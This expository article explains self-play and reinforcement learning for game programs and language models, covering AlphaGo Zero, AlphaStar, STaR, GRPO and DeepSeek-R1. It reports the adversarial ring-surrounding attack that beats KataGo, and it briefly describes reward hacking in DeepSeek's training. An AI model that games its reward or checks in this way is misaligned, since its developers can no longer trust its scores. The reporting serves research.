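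The second term is the same as in imitation training, except that the program copies its own search instead of a person. This improves the program because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network does alone. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, a 2023 paper on a successor program, adds that this works only if the values used in the search are accurate enough. The results of finished games help keep them accurate. If the network wrongly rates a kind of position as winning, the program plays into it, loses, and learns a lower value.

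A program that learns only from its own games could also overlook good moves to which its network gives a very low probability. To prevent this, the researchers mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with the noise making up a quarter of the total, so that any move had some chance of being tried. They also tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far, and used it to generate data only if it won more than 55 per cent.

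Training brought AlphaGo Zero's network to a professional level, and search added about 2,100 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. The full program was rated 5,185, and the network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, was rated 3,055. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors.

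Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, treated this cycle as a general model for training in his 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In his terms, the search amplifies the network into a stronger but slower player, and training distils that player back into a fast network. In other fields, a person could break a hard question into parts, have copies of a model answer them, and train the model to give the combined answer directly. But if the question is open, mistakes in combining the answers go uncorrected unless someone can check the result, whereas in Go the final result of the game can correct the search's mistakes.

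### With human games and without

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves from KGS. The imitation-trained network played better at first, but the self-taught player, AlphaGo Zero, overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had also passed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

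The imitation network was still better at predicting human moves. It predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49 per cent even though it had never processed a human game. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win those games, with an error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from the manuscript's table, although one sentence in the text gives the opposite ranking.) The comparison of winner predictions isn't quite even, because the researchers gave game results very little weight when they trained the imitation network, to stop it memorising them.

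A second, larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. Its strongest opponent was AlphaGo Master, a program that first learned from human games and then improved by self-play.

| Program | Human games in training? | Elo rating | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
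| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The plot that Karpathy uses to illustrate his second stage almost certainly comes from this paper, which has a figure with the same two curves. If so, the reinforcement learning curve belongs to AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, and the imitation curve belongs to a player that learned from amateurs and also used tree search. The horizontal line marks AlphaGo Lee, the program that beat Lee Sedol, not Lee himself. The figure shows that self-play from scratch overtook imitation of amateurs, but it doesn't show a second stage, in which reinforcement learning would start from a player trained by imitation.

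AlphaGo Master is better evidence for Karpathy's picture. It went through both stages, imitation and then self-play, and ended far above any human, so starting from human games didn't hold it to a human level. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, and it reached 4,858 points. About 1,100 of the 1,450 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero therefore came without dropping human games. The other 330 separate Master from Zero, and they also reflect the removal of some hand-designed inputs and evaluation methods that Master had kept. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Silver's new company, thus overstates the effect of dropping human games when it attributes the rise from about 3,700 to over 5,000 points to removing human pretraining and learning purely from self-play.

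### What made self-play work

Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge that AlphaGo Zero started with. The program had the exact rules, including the legal moves in every position and the method of scoring. Its network was structured to fit the board, and its design used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important.

The rules let the search work out exactly which position each move would lead to, which is impossible in, say, a negotiation with a person. They also ensured that every game ended within 722 moves with a winner, even when both sides played at random, so the program could learn something from its very first game.

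The program also generated games quickly, playing 4.9 million in the three-day run with about 0.4 seconds of computation per move. If the games averaged 200 moves, it ran about 1.6 trillion simulations, covering far more positions than people could ever record.

In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the program itself, so each side wins roughly half the games at every level, and the results remain informative as the program improves. A player who loses every game to a champion, or wins every game against beginners, can't tell from the results which moves were good.

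The same method worked in other games with these properties. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game chess match reported in DeepMind's 2018 paper, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its opponent was Stockfish, the program that Zhang and colleagues used to test their imitation models.

Later programs did without some of these advantages. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how MuZero, another DeepMind program, was not given the rules and had to learn what its moves would lead to. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that QZero, a Go program, used no human games and no search during training. After five months on seven graphics processors, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's. Both programs still had a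 clear result to learn from and could keep playing new games, so those two conditions seem harder to do without than exact rules or search.

### How superhuman the programs are

AlphaGo's network trained on human moves estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. The search also used that network's probabilities to decide which moves to explore, so move 37 started with almost no bonus and would be explored further only if it evaluated well. A value network trained on self-play games supplied part of those evaluations. Move 37 shows how a program first trained on human moves can choose moves that humans rarely would when it has another way to judge the outcome.

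But a rare and brilliant move isn't by itself evidence of superhuman ability. Lee won the fourth game with a move that AlphaGo had also given a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, Cade Metz reported in *Wired* at the time.

AlphaGo Zero gives better evidence of original play because its novelties were systematic. During training it found several standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It also learned in a different order from people, learning ladders (long capturing sequences that beginners learn early) only late in its training. In *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Silver said that AlphaZero exhibits "the essence of creativity".

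The evidence that AlphaGo Zero is superhuman is indirect. "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" reports no games between AlphaGo Zero and a person, but AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which had beaten the best human players. According to the paper, ratings based only on a program's games against related programs are unrealistically high, so its ratings also include earlier versions' matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Even with this correction, the conclusion depends on the assumption that a program that beats those earlier versions would also beat the people they beat.

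Later work found a case where this assumption fails. KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains by self-play in the style of AlphaZero and is stronger than any human in normal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs could easily beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

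People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. Some of the same researchers tested several defences in a follow-up paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents could beat every defence.

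KataGo still beats professionals who simply try to play good Go, but it is not superhuman in every position. Self-play trains a program on the positions that arise in its own games, so a program that never builds such rings on purpose gets little practice at defending them. Even though Go can be scored perfectly, scoring can correct only the mistakes that come up in those games.

### StarCraft, where human games mattered

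DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time without being able to see the whole map. DeepMind first trained it to imitate 971,000 games by players in the top 22 per cent (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). This version ranked above 84 per cent of human players, so it was weaker than most of the players it had copied. After reinforcement learning against a large pool of its own variants, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent.

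AlphaStar used human games as more than a starting point. Throughout reinforcement learning, it lost reward for moving too far from the version trained by imitation. It was also rewarded for following example human opening strategies, so that it kept practising a wide range of plans.

The researchers then ran an ablation, removing all human data to measure how much it contributed. The resulting program was far weaker than the version that had only imitated people, without any reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that useful strategies in StarCraft require thousands of coordinated actions before they give a player an advantage. Random play rarely produces such strategies, and weak programs can keep beating each other with crude plans.

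The ablation shows that self-play can fail to reach even the level of imitation in a game with a clear winner and a ready supply of opponents. It doesn't prove that human games are necessary, because it covered only one map and one pairing of the game's three races, with much less training than the full system had. More computation or a better way of exploring might have closed the gap.

### Whether to skip imitation altogether

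Later in 2025, after his essay with Silver, Richard Sutton criticised language models more directly in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal that would make one action better than another, so they have no basis for learning from the results of what they do. Patel suggested that human text could still be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this could work in principle, but that in practice researchers become locked into methods based on human knowledge.

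AlphaGo Master partly answers that worry, since starting from human games left it at most a few hundred points behind AlphaGo Zero and far above any person. Sutton's argument is stronger for systems that have to keep learning after their release. He and his former student Khurram Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build programs that learn continuously. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he now says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator and a program has to keep updating its approximations.

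Silver has similar objections to human data. In a *Wired* interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compares it to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to train a system without human data. According to Sequoia Capital, the system would learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". That world sounds like a simulator, and if it is, Sutton's point about the complexity of the real world also applies to his co-author Silver's plan.

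Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Three of the six new cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the case in which learning without human data went badly. The company appears to have published no results by early October 2026.

Karpathy responded to Sutton's interview in October 2025, in a post on X and an essay called *Animals vs Ghosts*. Sutton had pointed out that animals learn without anyone giving them correct answers to copy. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within tens of minutes, and it could not learn this by trying random muscle movements. Evolution has already built most of the ability into its brain. He thinks pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution in language models. He accepts AlphaZero as proof that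 learning from scratch can work, but considers Go too simple and closed to be strong evidence about the real world.

This is a good argument that a learner needs a head start, but it doesn't show that the head start has to come from human text. Animals got theirs from evolution, which selected them by whether they survived. That process is closer to reinforcement learning than to imitation, and it took hundreds of millions of years.

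Starting from nothing is much harder in language than in Go. Even a random game of Go has a winner, but a model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of about 100,000, like GPT-4's, has about a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing any particular ten-token answer. Nearly every attempt would get a reward of zero, so the model would have nothing to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the language model that came closest to AlphaGo Zero's approach, skipped supervised fine-tuning but still started from a model pretrained on human text.

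Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford have tested whether training without human data can prepare a model for real data. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* describes their method, in which one model writes short programs that produce sequences of symbols and another learns to predict the next symbol. The first model gets feedback on how much its sequences help the second one learn. With more computation, the second model became better at predicting real text, images, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. In another experiment, this training helped a model later learn faster from real data.

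The models were small, and a model that predicts better is still far from being a useful assistant. The researchers also say that the method can't teach a model facts about the world without exposing it to the world. That limit matters particularly for language, because the meanings of English words are set by convention. A program could work out the rules of arithmetic on its own, but it would have to learn from people, directly or through their writing, that "seven" means 7.

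## Learning from answers that a program can check

A model pretrained on human text already gets some of its attempts at a question right. If a program can identify the correct attempts, the model can train on them, then answer the questions again and repeat the cycle.

AlphaGo Zero went through a similar cycle, but it used tree search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone. Most methods for language models rely on repeated attempts instead.

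### Keeping the answers that pass

The simplest version is rejection sampling. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes it as supervised fine-tuning in which the current model writes several answers to each question and then trains on the best ones as if a person had written them. Patel notes that people find it much easier to pick a good answer than to write one. When a program can check the answers, it can pick them instead.

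Let r(x, y) be 1 if answer y to question x passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the average of

r(x, y) · log p_θ(y | x)

over questions from the training set and answers sampled from the old model. Wrong answers contribute zero, so what remains is the ordinary fine-tuning objective applied to the model's own correct answers.

Suppose the old model writes correct solution A 20 per cent of the time, a different correct solution B 5 per cent of the time, and wrong answers the other 75 per cent. Filtering removes the wrong answers, leaving 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. A model that fitted this data perfectly would write A and B in those proportions. It would always get this question right, but only with solutions the old model could already write. Success on the training questions has little use in itself, since people already know the answers.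 The method is worthwhile only if the habits behind those solutions also help on new questions.

### Two early experiments

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop in *STaR* to teach a model to reason in writing before it answers. They had thousands of questions with known answers but almost no examples of the reasoning that leads to them. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for every training question. They kept the reasoning that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it, and used the new model to write the next batch of reasoning.

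The loop stalls when the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from failed attempts. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the model produced such reasoning, they removed the hint and added the example to the training data, as though the model had solved the question unaided.

The researchers tested the method on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge with five options each. GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent when given only the worked examples, and 60.0 per cent after fine-tuning on the final answers alone. The basic loop raised this to 68.8 per cent, and adding the hints raised it to 72.5 per cent. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0 per cent after fine-tuning on final answers, and people score 89 per cent.

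The hints helped much less with school mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, the loop raised GPT-J's accuracy from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent, and the hints added only 0.6 percentage points. They produced usable reasoning for 0.5 per cent of the training problems. Being given the final answer evidently doesn't help the model much if it can't do the steps that lead to it.

A checker that compares only final answers can also pass bad reasoning, since a random guess among five options is right 20 per cent of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more attempts at a higher temperature, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and training on them made the model worse. The loop also needs a model that is good enough to begin with, and the small GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on addition.

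A year later, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a similar loop on much larger models, the company's PaLM 2 models. They called the method ReST-EM and described it in *Beyond Human Data* (2023). They used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to every mathematics problem and 64 to every programming problem. The checker compared final answers or ran the programs on test cases. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them.

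This raised accuracy on new MATH problems by about six percentage points, substantially more than fine-tuning on the human-written solutions did. But the comparison favoured the model's solutions, because each problem had up to ten of them and only one human solution. Singh and colleagues ran a fairer test on about 5,000 problems that the model had solved at least once. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on one human solution per problem, and another copy on one of the model's solutions per problem, chosen at random. The copy trained on the model's solutions still did better.

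The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from solutions close to what it would write anyway. More recent evidence fits this explanation. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model and Google's Gemma on worked mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The small Qwen model improved on some tasks outside mathematics and got worse on others, while Gemma got worse on all of them. However, Gemma had already been fine-tuned before the experiment, and the small Qwen model had not.

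In ReST-EM, most of the gain came in the first round. The larger PaLM 2 model scored 41 per cent on MATH after two rounds and 41.9 after three. On APPS, the second round lowered the score on new problems. Performance on the training problems kept rising steadily, so the models were probably overfitting to those problems. APPS had only about a third as many problems as MATH, which would make the overfitting worse.

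When the researchers collected three times as many solutions in a single round, the model reached 40.3 per cent, slightly less than it reached with further rounds. The supply of problems seems to have limited the model more than the supply of solutions did.

### Learning from wrong answers as well

Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, even though they also contain information. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes one remedy, V-STaR, which trains a separate verifier on both correct and incorrect solutions. V-STaR improved accuracy by 4 to 17 per cent over existing methods on common mathematics and coding tests.

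Policy-gradient methods, such as the one AlphaGo used in self-play, learn from the failures directly. For a language model, each sampled answer y changes the parameters in proportion to

A · ∂log p_θ(y | x)/∂θ

where A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If A were simply the checker's score of 1 or 0, wrong answers would again have no effect. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR approximates this special case.

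The expected score has to come from somewhere. PPO, an older and widely used method, trains a second network to predict it from the text so far. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its job is hard when the model writes long solutions and revises them along the way. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of G answers to the same question and uses their average score as the expected score. The advantage of answer i is

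Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the scores in the group.

If the model writes 8 answers and 2 are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones. Correct answers count for more when they are rare. If only 1 of the 8 answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, but if 7 are correct, each gets only +0.38.

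If all 8 answers are correct, or all 8 are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

This matters most for hard problems. If a model's success rate is 1 per cent, about 85 per cent of groups of 16 answers contain no correct answer (0.99¹⁶). If the rate is 1 in 10,000, only about one group in 625 contains a correct answer. A model trained with GRPO therefore learns fastest from problems that it solves only some of the time.

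GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a mistake that the model later corrects becomes more likely along with the correction. This tends to even out over many answers, as it does with blunders in won games of Go.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. The model is updated several times on each batch of answers, so the later updates use answers written by a slightly older version. GRPO divides an answer's new probability by its old one and ignores further gains once this ratio leaves a set range. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, a correct answer stops having any effect once it is 20 per cent more likely than when the model wrote it.

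*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned from worked solutions. The model's score rose from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH. Reinforcement learning with scores from a checker later became known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

A checker measures only part of what people want from an answer. A model could drift into unreadable text that happens to end in the right number, and the checker would give it full marks. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective becomes the expected reward minus β · KL, where

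KL = Σ p_θ(y | x) · log(p_θ(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

with the sum taken over all possible answers y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. The constant β sets how much the difference costs.

For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model gives the correct one a probability of 25 per cent. If training raises this to 95 per cent, the divergence is about 1.13. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, the penalty is only about 0.001, so it hardly discourages a change that raises the expected reward by 0.7. The penalty matters more for changes that bring no reward, because nothing else in the objective discourages them. Real answers are also thousands of tokens long, so the divergence can be much larger than it is here.

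DeepSeek loosened the restriction further by replacing the reference model with the latest version every 400 training steps. The penalty then discouraged sudden changes but let the model change a lot over the whole run. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) also omit it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, and say this is consistent with other large training runs.

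The penalty can also affect how varied the answers are. Cheng and colleagues analysed a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Without any penalty, training ends up using only the valid strategy that was most likely at the start. Even a very small penalty preserves the original preferences among the strategies that training favours. In the earlier example, the model would write solution A every time without the penalty, but would keep the 80 to 20 split between A and B with it.

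STaR and ReST-EM limit drift without a penalty term, by restarting training from the original model in every round. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the previous round's model. The two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting from the original model gave much better results on a different programming test.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a model could improve by learning from a checker, without any supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, describes the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored.

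The model's only instructions were to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between marked tags. It got one reward for a correct answer and another for using the tags, but none for reasoning in any particular way. At each training step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which came to about 5.3 million answers in 10,400 steps.

The researchers tracked the model's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students in which every answer is a number. Its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and to 86.7 per cent when it took a majority vote over several attempts. Both final scores are well above the average for the students who took part, who are much better at mathematics than most people. This meets the weakest standard for exceeding humans, which is doing better than a typical person.

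The model's answers also changed in ways that the researchers had not asked for. They grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. In one solution in the paper, the model stops partway through its algebra, notes "an aha moment" and starts again from the original equation.

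These habits appeared without fine-tuning on demonstrations, but the paper acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and with it many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People also check their work and write "wait" in online discussions. The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers is enough to make such habits common. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training can create abilities that the base model lacks.

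### Why DeepSeek put human examples back

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. The company went back to the base model and added several stages of training to make DeepSeek-R1.

The first stage used thousands of examples that people had helped to write. R1-Zero solved a set of problems, and the researchers kept the readable solutions with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, and a language model rewrote more using these as a guide. People then checked the output. The researchers say their motive was "primarily product-driven", since users prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud.

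DeepSeek next used reinforcement learning with a checker and added a reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. It then fine-tuned on a mixture of the model's best solutions and examples of other tasks. The mixture contained about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkers with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

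| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Science questions (GPQA) | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| R1 after the edited examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| R1 after the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 after the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
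| R1, finished | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

Training on the edited examples alone raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0 per cent. Reinforcement learning had taken millions of attempts to make this kind of reasoning common, but the base model could then learn much of it by imitating a few thousand solutions.

R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. This gives some support to DeepSeek's suspicion that human patterns of reasoning limit a model, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because R1 also differed in its data, rewards and range of tasks. R1 did far better on instructions and open-ended requests, where the quality of an answer depends largely on what people like.

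### How the gains grow with computation

DeepSeek used relatively little computation for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put it at 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, or 3.75 per cent of the computation used in pretraining. They add that computation for reinforcement learning grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. To measure the effect of such increases, they ran experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They had about 53,000 problems and set aside 1,000 of them for testing.

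They found that the gains follow an S-shaped curve. If R₀ is the share of answers that are correct at the start and C is the amount of computation, the share after training is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed to get halfway from the starting score to the ceiling, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent, the ceiling is 60 per cent, C_mid is 2,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 45 per cent after 2,000 GPU-hours, 50 per cent after 4,000 and about 57 per cent after 16,000. The last 12,000 hours add about 7 points, less than half of the 15 added by the first 2,000.

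Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Using a larger model raised the ceiling, as did some changes to the training recipe, while other changes only affected how quickly the model approached it. In one comparison, calculating the network's last step with greater numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. A plateau may therefore come from a flaw in the training software rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

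These ceilings apply to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curves don't show how far the gains extend to unfamiliar problems. Cheng and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect such curves, but in their experiments the fitted curves were more reliable for some subjects and mixtures of training data than for others.

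The ceiling also depends on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that studies of reinforcement learning usually take the starting model as given and don't examine how more pretraining would change the curve. The paper studies this in chess, using models that first learn from human play and then improve through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

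### What people still supply

People wrote the text that the base model learned from, and they supply most of the practice problems. They also supply the known answers, the test cases and the program that does the checking. Yang and colleagues imagine a future in which people only start the process and the model then acquires its own data. DeepSeek-R1 was a long way from that. Its developers collected the following reasoning problems for reinforcement learning:

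| Subject | Number of problems | What the program checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Whether the final answer matches a known one | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| Competition programming | 17,000 | Whether the code passes hidden tests | Errors that no test triggers |
| Repairing software | 8,000 | Whether the corrected code passes its tests | Errors that no test triggers |
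| Science | 22,000 | Whether the model picked the right option | Lucky guesses |
| Logic and puzzles | 15,000 | Whether the answer matches a known one | Lucky guesses and faulty reasoning |

The list leaves out mathematical proofs, because it is hard for a program to check a proof written in ordinary language. AlphaProof avoided this difficulty by writing its proofs in a formal language, but a person or a program must first translate each problem into that language.

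Building a good checker can take a lot of work. For another part of R1's training data, DeepSeek collected more than 7,000 programming problems from contest websites that don't publish their tests. A language model wrote programs that generated possible tests. To filter these, the researchers needed existing solutions that they knew to be right or wrong. They ran the solutions on the tests, threw out tests that correct solutions failed, and kept ones that exposed the errors in incorrect solutions.

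Some checkers are too slow to use millions of times. Running the tests for a large piece of software takes much longer than comparing two numbers. DeepSeek says this is why it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 was not much better at such tasks than DeepSeek's earlier model.

Other subjects have no reliable checker. For writing, DeepSeek used reward models based on human preferences, but only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last round of reinforcement learning. It limited their use because longer training led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys research up to April 2025 and still describes verifiable rewards as task-specific. It discusses uses of reward-based training in medicine and finance,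 although a diagnosis is harder to check than a sum.

The shortage of checkers would matter less if training on checkable problems also made models better at other tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, but Gemma's fell. On many other tasks too, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved the Qwen model's programming, but not its performance on every other task. Developers therefore can't count on mathematics training to improve a model at tasks that have no checker.

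## Learning from the model's own judgement

Most requests people make of a language model have no checker, but a developer can use the model itself to score the answers. The model answers each question several times and rates its answers, and the developer trains it on the ones it rated highest. This is rejection sampling again, with the model in place of the checker, so the scores can now be wrong.

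### The argument that nothing can be gained

One argument suggests that a model can't improve by training on answers it selects using its own ratings. The model computes both the answers and the ratings from its parameters and some random numbers. Processing information can't add to it, so the selected answers contain no information that the model lacked.

The step about processing is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the model's parameters and Y anything that the model computes from them. Then

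I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the parameters contain no information about last night's lottery numbers, I(X; W) is zero. I(Y; W) must then be zero too, however many answers the model samples and rates.

The weak point is the unstated premise that only new information can make a model better. In a Sudoku puzzle with a single solution, the printed digits and the rules already determine the completed grid, so filling it in adds no information in the theorem's sense. But filling it in takes work, which a completed grid saves the next person. Similarly, a model may find a good answer only by sampling fifty attempts and comparing them. Training on the result can let it give that answer at the first attempt.

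Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to the assumption, built into the classical measures of information, that the observer has unlimited computing power. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training program both have short descriptions. By the classical measures, the trained network contains hardly more information than those descriptions, because an observer with unlimited computing power could get the network just by running the program. Anyone else needs thousands of hours on specialised chips to find what the network contains about openings and tactics.

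They prove a simple version of this for pseudorandom number generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long sequence. A million-bit sequence generated from a 128-bit seed contains only 128 bits of information by the classical measure. But an observer with limited time and no access to the seed can't distinguish it from a million random bits, so for that observer the program has created nearly a million bits of information.

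A model learns nothing from random digits, however. Finzi and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, epiplexity, which measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A rough estimate is the area between the curve of a model's prediction error during training and that curve's final level. The estimate is large if the error falls a long way and keeps falling for a long time.

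To test the idea, the researchers used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict how a row that started as 64 random cells would look after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, the models quickly learned all they could. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained. The three rules are equally short and take the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

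Finzi and colleagues show that computation can create something worth learning but often doesn't. They add that epiplexity doesn't guarantee usefulness, since the structure a model learns may not help with the task someone cares about.

Their reply doesn't refute the inequality itself. A model trained on text from before 2020 can't find out who won an election in 2024 by rating its own guesses. It might work out a theorem that follows from axioms in its training data, because that takes more computation but no new information. In practice, people also supply the questions and the instructions for rating answers, so the training does add a little outside information.

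### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, turn this reply into a theory of how self-training works. They start from the observation that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Let r_self(y | x) be a score for answer y to question x that depends only on the original model. Sharpening is any process that moves the model's probability towards the answer with the highest score:

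π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r_self(y | x)

The simplest score is log p(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model may need training to produce its own most probable answer, because it generates one token at a time and the most probable first token need not begin that answer.

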